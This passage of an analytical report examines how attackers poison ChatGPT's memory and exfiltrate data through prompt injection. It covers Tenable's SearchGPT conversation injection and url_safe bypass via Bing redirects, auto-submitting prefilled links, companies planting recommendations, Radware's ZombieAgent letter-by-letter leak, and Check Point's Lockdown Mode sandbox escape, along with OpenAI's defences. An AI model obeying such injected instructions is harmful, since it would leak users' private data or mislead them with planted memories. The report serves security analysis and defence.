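In all four chats, the hidden line could still lead ChatGPT to recommend the shop immediately. For a single file from a stranger, an unpersonalised temporary chat that the user never saves gives the best protection, because it blocks both the new claim and the old one. The user has to supply any background again, which becomes tiresome over weeks of work with outside documents. A private project with project-only memory suits such work better, ideally one for each client or source.

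### Privacy, convenience or security

OpenAI presented project-only memory mainly as a convenient way to organise work. Its release note described a "focused, self-contained space" for long-running or sensitive work, and OpenAI's training site, OpenAI Academy, recommended it for client management, to avoid "context spillover". Willison welcomed it as the control over old conversations that he had requested in May 2025 for reasons unrelated to attackers.

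OpenAI also suggests that healthcare and other regulated organisations use project-only memory if they turn on the newer, automatically written memory. It warns that the setting does not make it acceptable to enter protected health information.

Temporary chats began as a privacy control, and the option to personalise them made them more convenient. Locked chats are also for privacy, mainly from people who share the user's device or see their screen. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) points out that locking does not change how OpenAI stores conversations or uses them for training.

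When OpenAI made Lockdown Mode available to all logged-in users in June 2026, it called the feature an "advanced security setting" and named prompt injection as the threat. Its release notes for project-only memory, personalised temporary chats and locked chats did not describe those features that way or name prompt injection as a threat, and OpenAI tied none of them to a security report. Project-only memory reduced the risk from poisoned memories as a side effect, but once temporary chats could be personalised, poisoned memories could affect them too.

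## Barriers between outside content and memory, tested by Tenable and Radware

Project-only memory and temporary chats protect only the people who choose them. By late 2025, OpenAI also had two automatic barriers between outside content and memory. A separate model with no access to memories read web pages for ChatGPT, and a chat that had used a connected app, such as Gmail, could not use memory afterwards. Two security companies, Tenable and Radware, got past these barriers. Tenable planted a memory through the browsing model, and Radware had ChatGPT use memory first and the connected app second.

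### A separate model for reading web pages

HackedGPT, Tenable's November 2025 report on seven weaknesses and attack techniques, described how ChatGPT browsed the web. When a user asked about a web page, a second language model, which called itself SearchGPT, read the page and wrote an answer. ChatGPT passed this answer on unchanged or used it to write its own reply. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories or the rest of the conversation. In one example, the user had a saved memory requesting emojis in every response, but SearchGPT's answer had none.

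Keeping users' data away from SearchGPT helps prevent theft, because a hostile page can't trick a model into revealing information it doesn't have. Tenable found SearchGPT extremely easy to mislead, so users' safety depended on this separation. In May 2024, Rehberger had guessed that OpenAI used a second model to check web pages for instructions, whereas SearchGPT's job was to read the pages in ChatGPT's place.

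But SearchGPT's text still went to ChatGPT, which had the memories and the bio tool. Tenable wrote a page that made SearchGPT end its answer with instructions addressed to ChatGPT. These became part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and ChatGPT followed them when it replied to the user's next message. Tenable calls this conversation injection. It used a similar method to make ChatGPT save a memory, and the "Memory updated" notice appeared as usual.

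An attacker could plant instructions in the comments on someone else's website, such as a popular news site. Tenable tested this with comments under posts on its own test blogs. ChatGPT could also reach a malicious page that the user had not named. Tenable built a site about a team called LLM Ninjas, and ChatGPT found it when asked an ordinary question about the team. The site showed the instructions only to OpenAI's software and gave other visitors a harmless page, so a user who checked the page would have seen nothing wrong.

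The instructions SearchGPT added to its answer would normally have been visible to the user. Tenable hid them using a bug in the ChatGPT website that kept part of the text off the screen, although the model could still read it. Fixing the bug would have made the attack easier to notice, but ChatGPT would still have received the instructions.

### What Tenable showed on GPT-4o and GPT-5

Tenable did most of its research on GPT-4o and repeated some of it after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Tenable says in its summary that the vulnerabilities are present in GPT-5, but it did not publish demonstrations of all of them on that model.

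| Demonstration | What happened | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | A blog comment caused a link to a malicious site to appear in the summary | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Comment | A blog comment caused ChatGPT to send out private data through images after the user's next message | GPT-5 |
| Search | A hostile page that came up in a web search changed the answer | GPT-4o and GPT-5 |
| Memory | ChatGPT saved an instruction to send out private data with every later response | GPT-4o only |

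The comment demonstration shows that SearchGPT's text could still control ChatGPT on GPT-5. Only the last step, using the bio tool, has not been demonstrated on that model. OpenAI may have trained GPT-5 to be more careful with the tool, so the GPT-4o result does not show that this step would work on GPT-5. Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories on the live ChatGPT website in 2026, but they used documents, which do not pass through the browsing model. Tenable gave no success rates for any of its demonstrations.

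Three of the four attacks also had to get past url_safe, OpenAI's check on links and images. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains that the check always accepted addresses at bing.com. Bing's search results use these addresses to redirect visitors to other sites, so any site Bing had indexed, including an attacker's, could be reached through an address that the check accepted. Tenable could not add stolen text to these addresses, so it leaked data one letter at a time.

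The url_safe check and the browsing model failed in similar ways. The check examined only the first address, not where it led. The browsing model kept memories away from the hostile page but let the page's instructions through. OpenAI acknowledged the problem with redirects in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), which explains why a list of trusted sites is not enough.

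### Fixed and unfixed findings

Tenable wrote that it had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the vulnerabilities, but HackedGPT does not specify which. Four of its advisories give more detail:

| Finding | Full report sent to OpenAI | Last recorded status |
|---|---|---|
| Bing links passed url_safe | December 10, 2024 | No fix |
| SearchGPT could cause memory writes | December 30, 2024 | No fix |
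| Search results could carry hidden instructions | December 30, 2024 | No fix |
| Links could submit a prompt by themselves | April 15, 2025 | OpenAI reported a fix on July 11, 2025 |

The timelines for the three findings without a fix end in March 2025, so they do not show what OpenAI did later. Tenable used the Bing weakness in the GPT-5 demonstrations, so it lasted at least until GPT-5 came out that August. Tenable has not published a later status for the memory finding.

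Tenable had difficulty submitting the memory report. Replies from OpenAI's support address referred Tenable three times to Bugcrowd, OpenAI's bug bounty platform, although Tenable explained that it could not use the platform. On December 30, an OpenAI employee confirmed that Tenable had the right address. Tenable asked for updates six times between January and mid-March, and its timeline records no answer.

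OpenAI gave the search finding slightly more attention. According to Tenable's *OpenAI SearchGPT Results Tampering with Prompt Injection* (2025), OpenAI replied in January that it was looking into the problem, and twice promised to ask the responsible teams about it. The problem was still not fixed when Tenable published the finding on March 24, 2025.

Rehberger had reported several url_safe bypasses to OpenAI in October 2024, two months before Tenable did, and Tenable credits his similar research. Two independent reports that url_safe trusted too many domains gave OpenAI good reason to replace the method instead of removing domains one by one.

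### Links that submit a prompt by themselves

OpenAI lets anyone create a link that opens ChatGPT with a prompt already in the message box. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) reports that ChatGPT also submitted the prompt as soon as the page loaded. Clicking such a link could therefore send ChatGPT a stranger's request to save a memory, even though the user had typed nothing.

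The barriers around web pages and connected apps gave no protection here, because the text reached ChatGPT as the user's own message, which the model is supposed to obey. The prompt could also include an instruction to open a malicious page, so one click was enough to start an indirect prompt injection.

OpenAI's first fix took two weeks to roll out and reached all users on April 30. On May 6, Tenable found that the problem persisted, and two days later OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. On July 11, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI reported that it had improved the link check and added protection against automatic submission.

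That protection uses the Sec-Fetch-Site header, a label that the browser attaches to a request. It indicates whether the request came from the same website, a different one, or directly from the user, for example through the address bar. A web page cannot change the label, so ChatGPT's website can detect that a prompt arrived through someone else's link, even if its wording looks like something the user might have typed.

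OpenAI made this change in response to Tenable's report. Two sources, each weak on its own, suggest that the protection worked, although Tenable did not record a retest and HackedGPT still described automatic submission in November without mentioning the fix. In *ChatGPT Auto Submit Query*, the programmer eeriemyxi (2026) published a script to restore automatic submission, explaining that ChatGPT filled in the prompt but did not send it, for security reasons. In *No ?q= Endpoint, No Excuse, This is why ChatGPT Is Falling Behind*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained about the extra click. This user wanted to search from the browser's address bar, so OpenAI may have stopped automatic submission there too.

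### Companies that plant recommendations

Microsoft (2026) found ordinary businesses using pre-filled links for marketing. Their websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button that opens an assistant with a prompt asking for a summary of the page. The prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. Microsoft calls this AI recommendation poisoning.

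Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and identified 50 different prompts of this kind ("over 50" in the post's introduction) from 31 companies in 14 industries. Some of the companies provided health or financial services, and one sold security products. All were real businesses, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers among them. The most aggressive prompts were designed to place whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory. Website owners could add the buttons with free software.

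ChatGPT was among the targets. Microsoft's examples of such links include two ChatGPT addresses and others for Copilot, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Microsoft does not break down the 50 prompts by assistant, so the number aimed at ChatGPT is unknown.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not measure how many succeeded. It reports only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its example of a successful memory write uses a fictional website and an unnamed assistant. Microsoft's warning that the reader's assistant "may already be compromised" therefore goes further than its data.

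The practice may also be more common than the count suggests. Microsoft looked only at links in email, so it would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. It recommends that other companies search for words such as "remember" and "trusted", which a less direct prompt could avoid. Dash and colleagues found the same weakness in filters against memory poisoning.

Microsoft published its findings seven months after OpenAI reported its protection against automatic submission. If that protection was working, a ChatGPT user who clicked one of these buttons would have seen the prompt and had to press send. A user who read the whole prompt could delete the line about remembering the company. But people click the button to get a summary, and many may send the prompt without reading to the end. Nobody has published a test of how often this happens.

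Once the user presses send, the request is hard to tell apart from a genuine one. A keyword search like the one in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* would count the resulting memory as one of the few that users asked for.

### Memory and connected apps in the same chat

A connected email account is an obvious source of outside instructions, because anyone can send the user a message. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes two rules that OpenAI used to prevent such instructions from having lasting effects:

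- Once ChatGPT had used a connected app in a chat, it could not use memory in that chat.
- ChatGPT could not open a web address that an attacker had placed in memory.

The first rule stopped a malicious email from planting a memory when ChatGPT read the inbox. The second countered attacks like SpAIware, which relied on such an address. Radware gave no date for either rule, and nothing connects them to a particular security report.

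Zvika Babo, a researcher at Radware, found that the first rule stopped ChatGPT from using memory after Gmail, but not from loading memory and then using Gmail. The rule also did not cover files that the user shared directly with ChatGPT. Instructions in such a file could create, change or delete memories, as Rehberger had shown with documents in 2024.

Babo's attack began with a shared file that planted two instructions in memory. One told ChatGPT to find a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions whenever the user sent a message. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user shared. In later chats, ChatGPT loaded these memories, opened the inbox and followed the instructions in the email before answering the user.

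This also got around the second rule, because ChatGPT took the attacker's web addresses from the email, not from memory. The memory only contained an instruction to look there. ChatGPT refused to add stolen text to an address, so Babo supplied a separate address for each letter and digit. Because the detailed instructions were in an email, an attacker could presumably have changed them by sending another one, much as Rehberger did with his GitHub page.

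Radware does not explain how ChatGPT could save sensitive information to memory if it opened Gmail at the start of each chat, since the first rule should have prevented it from doing so afterwards. ChatGPT may have saved the information before opening Gmail, or the rule may have been looser than Radware described. This does not affect the main attack, which only required ChatGPT to read memory before using the app.

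Radware also showed that an attack could cause harm without stealing data. It changed medical history stored in memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful, misleading medical advice. If the change came through a shared file, neither rule could have stopped the attack, because it needed no connected app or outside address.

Other attacks in the same research did not use memory. In one, a malicious email made ChatGPT collect addresses from the inbox and send them to the attacker's server, which forwarded the email to each address. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. The memory version took more effort because the user first had to share the attacker's file, but it continued in every new chat.

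The evidence that the attack worked is fairly strong because Bugcrowd reproduced it, so OpenAI did not have to rely on Radware's account alone. Radware reported a 100 percent success rate for an improved version, but did not say how many attempts it made or which of its attacks this was. In its press release, Radware (2026) quoted an executive who said attackers were already exploiting the "blind spot" such agents create, but it identified no victims.

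### The December 2025 fix

Babo submitted his report through Bugcrowd on September 26, 2025, then sent further details the next day and the improved version on September 29. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack on September 30 and forwarded the report to OpenAI. On October 28, after Radware asked for an update, Bugcrowd contacted OpenAI again. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on December 16, 81 days after the first report, and Radware published its findings on January 8, 2026.

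OpenAI fixed the vulnerability in response to a security report, but it is unclear what the fix changed. Radware's timeline records only that OpenAI fixed the vulnerability, and TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* noted that Radware had not explained how. OpenAI may have blocked the attacker's web addresses, prevented shared files from writing to memory, or restricted what a memory could make ChatGPT do with a connected app. Any of these would have stopped the attack that Radware demonstrated.

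OpenAI probably did not stop all memory writes from files, since Pulipaka and colleagues still planted memories with documents in 2026. No published evidence shows whether OpenAI closed the gap in the order of events. It is safest to conclude that the fix stopped the attack Radware had reported, but that a variant that sent data out another way might still have worked.

A complete ban on using memory before connected apps would have been difficult, because OpenAI offers that combination as a feature. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* gives the example of a user who asks the design app Canva for a business flyer, where the app can use a saved memory that the business is dog walking. A ban on combining the two in either order would have ended this kind of personalisation even for users with no poisoned memories.

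### Tracking where content came from

In both attacks, ChatGPT lost track of where text had come from. A stranger's blog comment became part of SearchGPT's answer, then part of ChatGPT's side of the conversation, and finally a saved memory. Radware's file planted an instruction in one chat, and ChatGPT treated it as the user's own wish in the next. The rule blocked nothing because no connected app had been used when that second chat began.

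Software could instead label outside text, as Rehberger suggested in 2024, and pass the label on to anything a model writes after reading it. SearchGPT's answer would carry the label because SearchGPT had read a web page. Once the answer entered the chat, the software would block the bio tool or ask the user to confirm each memory.

The same method would have interrupted Radware's attack at two points. First, ChatGPT would have needed permission to save anything after reading the shared file. Second, if the user had given permission by mistake, the memory would have kept its label, and the software could have required another confirmation before that memory led ChatGPT to open the inbox. The order in which ChatGPT used memory and Gmail would not have mattered.

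Labeling individual memories would also be less disruptive than Dongol's rule of treating all stored memory as outside content, because memories that came only from the user's words could remain trusted.

The method would make users confirm some harmless memories. If ChatGPT saves a memory after reading both a web page and a message from the user, the software can't determine which of them influenced the model, so it has to treat the page as the source. ChatGPT often searches the web without being asked, and a user who mentions being vegetarian after such a search would have to confirm the memory even though no attacker was involved. This drawback seems acceptable, since chats without outside content would work as before.

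Labels also fail if the software attaches the wrong one. Text that a user copies from a website and pastes into ChatGPT looks as if the user wrote it. So does a pre-filled prompt, but in that case the browser detects that the user came from another site, and OpenAI's protection against automatic submission uses that information. This protection is the only fix in Tenable's advisories that depends on where a request came from. Once the user presses send, the information no longer helps unless ChatGPT keeps a record that someone else wrote the prompt.

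Radware's threat advisory *ZombieAgent* (2026) criticises AI companies' safeguards as largely rule-based and reactive, because attackers can write prompts that obey the rules and still do harm. Radware, which sells protection for AI agents, recommends monitoring agents' behaviour for actions that differ from what the user wanted. Radware is right about the rules it defeated, but they failed because they checked the order of events and where an address was stored. A rule about origin would have covered both versions of the attack. Monitoring could help catch what such a rule misses, but it depends on inferring what the user intended, which an attacker can try to disguise.

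### OpenAI's current rule for connected apps

OpenAI no longer describes a general ban on memory after ChatGPT uses a connected app. Its current help page says ChatGPT may remember relevant information from an app unless the app or the connected source restricts this. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* adds that some app calls, sensitive sources, research workflows and connected content can prevent ChatGPT from saving new memories. For Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, OpenAI says that whether ChatGPT can save memories depends on the source, the workflow and product restrictions.

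These rules consider where information came from, which is an improvement on considering only the order of events. But OpenAI does not list the sources that block memory writes, so users can't tell whether an email from a stranger could lead to a new memory. It also does not describe any limit on what a memory from an outside source can make ChatGPT do later. OpenAI now says that memory can use content from connected apps, such as Gmail, in some plans and regions. This change gives outside content a more direct route into memory than the earlier ban allowed. OpenAI has not linked the change to Radware's report.

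Outside content can also enter a chat after it has started. Where the feature is available, a user can ask ChatGPT to follow a Slack channel, and new messages arrive in the conversation. A safeguard that checked only the beginning of a chat would miss those messages, so it would have to check again before each memory write.

Users can make an attack like Radware's easier to notice by setting ChatGPT to ask every time before it reads from a connected app, where that option is available. If a planted memory told ChatGPT to open the inbox during a conversation about dinner, the user would see an unexpected request. The setting does not control what ChatGPT remembers, so after a user approves a request to read an email, it does not make ChatGPT ask again before saving something from that email.

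## The public-address rule for links and Lockdown Mode

Radware's ZombieAgent attack got data out of ChatGPT by having it open a different web address for each letter. On January 28, 2026, about three weeks after Radware published its findings, OpenAI explained that ChatGPT may now open an address without asking the user only if an independent crawler has already seen that exact address. In February, the company introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that switches off or limits features that contact outside servers. Both controls make it harder to steal what ChatGPT remembers about a user, but neither stops a hostile page or file from planting a false memory.

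### How the public-address rule works

The rule depends on an index of public web addresses. OpenAI builds it with a crawler, software that visits public pages and records their addresses, much as a search engine does. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. Before ChatGPT fetches a page or image by itself, OpenAI's software looks for the full address in this index:

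1. If the exact address is there, ChatGPT fetches it automatically.
2. If it is missing, the software either tells the model to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

Suppose a hidden instruction tells ChatGPT to load an image from an attacker's site and add the user's home town to the end of the address. The crawler may have visited the site's front page, but it can't have visited the longer address, because ChatGPT has just created it. OpenAI warns the user that it could not verify the link and that opening it might reveal part of the chat to an outside site. The warning includes the address, which the user can copy or open.

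OpenAI considered allowing only well-known websites and gave two reasons for rejecting the idea. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, which is how Tenable had used Bing links to get past url_safe. People also visit far more sites than a short list could hold, and frequent false alarms can train them to click through warnings without thinking.

The public-address rule can also cause false alarms. A page published an hour ago may not be in the index yet, and a private link to a shared document should never be there. OpenAI gives no figures on how often users see the warning, so it is hard to judge how well the rule avoids false alarms.

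It is also unclear when OpenAI began using the rule. Rehberger connects it with the protections that appeared around August 2025. Press coverage of ZombieAgent described a similar rule in the December 2025 fix, under which ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the address was in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it in the chat. OpenAI may have extended the rule to different parts of ChatGPT at different times. OpenAI's post does not credit any outside report, but it gave researchers a public explanation of the check, which Embrace The Red had asked for in 2025.

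### What the rule does not cover

OpenAI published a technical paper with the post, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. It addresses an attack in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, the model has access to private information, and the attacker can read the logs of a server that the model contacts. OpenAI aims to stop the model from quietly leaking that information in the URLs it requests.

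OpenAI does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. The recipe page used to plant a false claim about mushrooms would pass the check because it is public. ChatGPT could open it automatically, read the hidden line and save the false claim to memory.

Addresses that the user types are an exception. Rehberger writes on Embrace The Red that, as he understands it, ChatGPT treats an address in a user's message as safe for the rest of that chat, though this is not a finding from the paper. The exception is sensible because people often ask about pages that no crawler has found. It is less safe when the user pastes in someone else's text, which may contain addresses the user never noticed.

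### How much can still leak

The model can still reveal information through which public address it opens. Rehberger demonstrated this in 2023, and he notes that OpenAI acknowledges it in its paper as a remaining weakness. An attacker can put up pages, wait for the crawler to record them and assign a meaning to each one.

As with url_safe, each choice among n addresses reveals at most log₂ n bits, so k requests reveal at most k × log₂ n bits. With 36 addresses, each request reveals at most about 5.2 bits, so an attacker would need at least 11 requests to send a 16-digit card number, which contains about 53 bits. Rehberger points out that someone could use thousands of addresses. With 4,096, each request could carry 12 bits, and five requests would be enough for the card number.

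This calculation covers only what an attacker can learn from which address ChatGPT opens. An attacker can also learn from whether a request arrives at all. If ChatGPT opens a certain page only when the user has mentioned an illness, a single visit reveals that the user mentioned one.

Even so, the rule greatly reduces how much an attacker can steal. SpAIware could put a whole message into one image address, while this method needs many requests to send a sentence, and the model has to follow the code correctly each time. The method is still a threat to short secrets such as a password or a diagnosis.

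Rehberger called the rule a significant improvement and proposed two ways to limit the remaining leak. ChatGPT could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it, so that a second visit would not reach the attacker's server, or it could block repeat visits to the same address within a session. He had not tested whether OpenAI already did either.

Under such a limit, an attacker with one address per letter could not send the word "hello", which needs the address for "l" twice. A cleverer code would send more, but if each of 36 addresses works only once, a session can leak at most about 140 bits. Rehberger notes that requests can also arrive out of order. If the order is lost completely, the attacker learns only which addresses ChatGPT opened. That is at most 36 bits, slightly more than a ten-digit phone number contains.

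An attacker could raise this ceiling by preparing more pages. Poisoned memory would also get around it, because a planted instruction takes effect again in the next chat, where the count would start from zero. A daily or weekly limit for the whole account would work better against attacks through memory.

### Products and channels outside the rule

Rehberger's last concern was that some of OpenAI's own developers might not know about the rule and build products without it. OpenAI had already left url_safe out of its iOS and macOS apps. PromptArmor describes a similar weakness in OpenAI's platform for developers. In its example, an app detects a malicious image in an answer and blocks it. A developer then opens the flagged conversation in OpenAI's log viewer, which displays the image and so sends the user's data to the attacker. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published its rule by then.

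Data can also leave without ChatGPT opening any web address. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reported such a leak from the environment where ChatGPT runs code. Code there was not supposed to reach the internet, but it could still make DNS lookups, which turn a website's name into a numerical address. These lookups reach a server that the name's owner controls, so they can carry hidden data to that owner. One malicious prompt was enough to leak a user's messages and uploaded files.

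OpenAI finished fixing this flaw on February 20, 2026, about three weeks after it published the public-address rule. The Hacker News (2026) described the fix as a response to Check Point's disclosure, but OpenAI said it had already found the problem itself. Nobody has reported any victims.

*The Framing Gap*, a study from August 2026, offers some evidence on how well ChatGPT's defences work together. It tested hidden instructions that told a model to send out a secret. The instructions succeeded in up to 100 percent of trials on a model reached through the developer interface, but in none of 48 valid trials on ChatGPT. If the trials were independent, the true success rate on ChatGPT could still have been as high as 6 percent. The study does not attribute the result to any particular defence, so it can't be counted as a test of the public-address rule.

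### What Lockdown Mode changes

OpenAI released Lockdown Mode on February 13, 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Teachers. On June 4, it began extending the setting to personal accounts, including free ones, and to small businesses that manage their own subscription. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) says the setting is for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI believes most users do not need it. The June update slightly broadened the intended use to include times when someone is willing to give up features for stricter protection.

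The table is based on OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the current help page.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Only cached pages, which may be out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and does not fetch them from the web; uploads and image generation still work |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace | No network access, even if the user would approve it |
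| Files for data analysis | ChatGPT cannot download them but can use those the user uploads |
| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant | No change to network access |

Cached browsing prevents the leak that the public-address rule still allows. ChatGPT reads a copy of the page inside OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives no request, and the attacker can't learn anything from which address the model chose. OpenAI calls these restrictions deterministic, meaning they apply whatever the model does. If a hidden instruction leads the model to try to open a live page, the software blocks the attempt.

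Personal users turn on Lockdown Mode under Security. They can turn it off for a single chat, for instance to run deep research. In organisations, an administrator creates a role with Lockdown Mode and assigns people to it. If someone's other role would allow a feature that Lockdown Mode blocks, the Lockdown Mode role takes priority.

OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels in the same announcement. They appear beside certain features in ChatGPT and Codex, and appeared in Atlas before OpenAI retired it. The labels inform users but do not block anything. In Codex, the screen where a developer gives the assistant internet access shows the label and explains the risks and when such access is appropriate. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it decides the risk has fallen enough. The announcement covers network features and does not mention memory.

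### Connected apps

On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode stops ChatGPT from accessing outside services live or changing anything in them when doing so would conflict with the mode's protections. It also turns off ChatGPT's finance and shopping-agent features.

Organisations get less automatic protection because Lockdown Mode does not switch off every app in their workspaces. Some of their work depends on apps, so administrators decide which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against allowing untrusted apps, and against letting ChatGPT write to a trusted app if an attacker could see the result. For example, if ChatGPT adds a customer's details to a document that outsiders can open, the data has leaked even though ChatGPT contacted only an approved service.

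Reading from a trusted app is safer because it changes nothing that an attacker could see. But it brings private data into the chat, which could then leak through any other open channel. An administrator therefore has to consider which apps are enabled together. For example, an email app that can only read may be harmless by itself but dangerous if another enabled app can post to a public channel.

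### Willison's praise and the problem of memory

Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Help* that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". He has long warned about systems that combine what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Removing any one of the three prevents data theft, and he considers the ability to send information the easiest to restrict without making the system much less useful. He also liked that Lockdown Mode does not rely on another AI model to recognise attacks, since an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

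*The Framing Gap* only partly supports this preference. A blocked network request stays blocked however the attacker phrases the instruction, but a separate detector in the study also recognised every reworded attack, and it raised no false alarms. Written rules for the model that carried out the task were less dependable. A policy against disclosing a secret "in any form" reduced leaks from 31.9 percent to zero, but leaks rose to 48.8 percent when the policy listed particular behaviours without that phrase.

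But Willison also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings do not offer robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI's description of the intended users supports this conclusion. The Decoder called Lockdown Mode a "band-aid" because it leaves prompt injection unsolved.

OpenAI acknowledges that hidden instructions can still reach ChatGPT through cached pages and uploaded files and make an answer wrong. It also states that Lockdown Mode "does not change memory". A file that a user uploads in Lockdown Mode could therefore plant a preference for a certain lender in memory, and ChatGPT could recommend that lender months later, even if no data ever leaves.

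A planted instruction to steal data also stays in memory. While Lockdown Mode is on, ChatGPT should have no way to send the data out. If the user then turns the setting off for one chat, ChatGPT may load the same memory with its usual network access. The public-address rule would still apply to links, but agent mode and connected apps would be available again. This follows from how OpenAI describes the two features, but nobody has published a test of it.

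Lockdown Mode deserves Willison's praise for protecting against data theft, which is the only threat OpenAI claims it addresses. It does almost nothing to prevent false memories, so users who want protection from both have to combine settings. They could turn on Lockdown Mode and either turn memory off or open unfamiliar files in an unpersonalised temporary chat.

OpenAI could have Lockdown Mode block memory writes once a chat contains a web page or an uploaded file. Rehberger proposed a similar restriction in 2024. The block would also stop ChatGPT from saving some memories that users want, but people who turn on Lockdown Mode have already agreed to lose features they like.

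### The bypass through HTML previews

On November 5, 2026, Check Point published a way around Lockdown Mode that used HTML previews, a feature missing from OpenAI's list of restrictions. The previews, added to ChatGPT in February, display web code from an answer as a working page inside the chat. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), the preview ran in a sandbox, a closed-off area that could not read the app's data or contact outside servers without the user's consent.

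The sandbox failed because OpenAI had put the check in the wrong place. ChatGPT intercepted a preview's attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's permissions still allowed new windows and let them run outside the sandbox. Check Point found a way to open a window that ChatGPT did not intercept, and that window could contact any server.

In the desktop app, this required no click. Check Point built a custom GPT that sent the victim's messages to its server during an ordinary conversation. In a browser, the victim first had to click inside the preview. A malicious prompt or a shared chat could also start the attack. Check Point also used the window to show a fake ChatGPT update.

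Some descriptions of the attack claimed more than Check Point demonstrated. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to access to the "entire chat history". Brinsa (2026) points out in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open* that Check Point showed only the theft of chat messages, although it wrote that whole histories and uploaded files could have leaked. Check Point did not test whether a planted memory could trigger the attack. This seems possible, since Lockdown Mode leaves memory on and a stored instruction could call for a preview in every chat.

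After Check Point reported the flaw, OpenAI fixed it on September 18 by removing the two permissions that let windows open and escape. This is a stronger fix than a better interception script would have been, because the browser itself now blocks the window. Check Point repeated its attack and confirmed that it no longer worked. The reports mention no real victims. Personal users who turned on Lockdown Mode when it reached them in June may have been exposed for up to three and a half months.

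A week before Check Point's publication, the security company Parameter Labs described a separate flaw in the same preview feature, which OpenAI has also fixed. If a victim opened a shared chat and clicked the preview once, the attacker's code would run as if it came from ChatGPT's own website. The Hacker News reported that this code could make requests in the victim's name, so it might have been able to change memories without involving the model. Parameter Labs did not present the flaw as an attack on memory.

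In September, Check Point had also reported a leak between users' accounts. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) traces it to an internal service that delivers software packages to the environments where ChatGPT runs code. Two accounts that should have been isolated could exchange messages through this service, and an attacker could use it to run hidden tasks with the victim's connected apps. Lockdown Mode still lets ChatGPT analyse uploaded files, and it is unclear whether the mode would have prevented this attack.

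Brinsa argues that in both the DNS leak and the preview bypass, OpenAI had blocked the routes it had thought of, and the data left by another. OpenAI similarly warns on its help page that risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities". A safer design would block all outgoing traffic from a locked chat except for specific exceptions, so new features would start without network access. With a list of restrictions, OpenAI has to remember to add each new feature. Eleven days after fixing the preview bypass, OpenAI launched dots, which the Lockdown Mode help page does not mention.

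## Automatically written memory and its review tools since June 2026

Lockdown Mode leaves memory unchanged, so users who suspect a planted claim have to find and remove it in ChatGPT's memory settings. In October 2025, OpenAI made the list of saved memories easier to search and sort. In June 2026, it replaced the list, for most users, with synthesised memory, a profile that a background process writes and revises from past chats. Users can correct this profile and often see which chats or files influenced an answer, but they can no longer inspect every remembered item.

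### Additions to the saved-memory list in 2025

On October 15, 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now manage saved memories automatically, so users would no longer run out of space. Plus and Pro subscribers got the feature first, on the website. They could also search their memories, sort them by date and choose which ones ChatGPT should prioritize. According to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI prepares automatic memory management for ChatGPT*, ChatGPT would monitor which details were most relevant. In TechRadar's example, toddler sleep schedules gain priority after a parent has asked about them for a week, while a sourdough starter not mentioned for months loses it.

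According to OpenAI's FAQ from late 2025, the memories with the highest priority were "top of mind" and the rest appeared in grey. Users could move a memory up or down, or turn automatic management off.

Sorting by date helps someone who opened a suspicious file yesterday, because the newest memories appear together. Searching helps if the user knows what to look for, such as the name of a shop. Automatic prioritisation offers less protection, because OpenAI describes it as based on relevance, not on where a memory came from. A planted preference for a kitchen shop might drop in priority while the user talks about other things and rise again when they start planning a new kitchen, which is when it can do harm.

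The FAQ also described a version history, which let users view earlier versions of their saved memories and restore one by date. This was the most useful addition against an attacker. If an injection deleted every memory, as in one of Rehberger's 2024 tests, the user could restore the list from before the attack. Restoring an old version should also remove a planted memory, though the user would probably lose any genuine memories saved since. OpenAI offers version history only on some plans and platforms. It did not present any of these additions as a response to a security report.

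### What changed in June 2026

On June 4, 2026, OpenAI began releasing its new memory system to Plus and Pro users in the United States. It planned to extend the system to other countries, the Free plan and the cheaper Go plan over the following weeks. The system is the third version of the "dreaming" process behind the 2025 profile. OpenAI wrote that it had cut the computing power needed to serve free users to about a fifth, which made a wide release practical.

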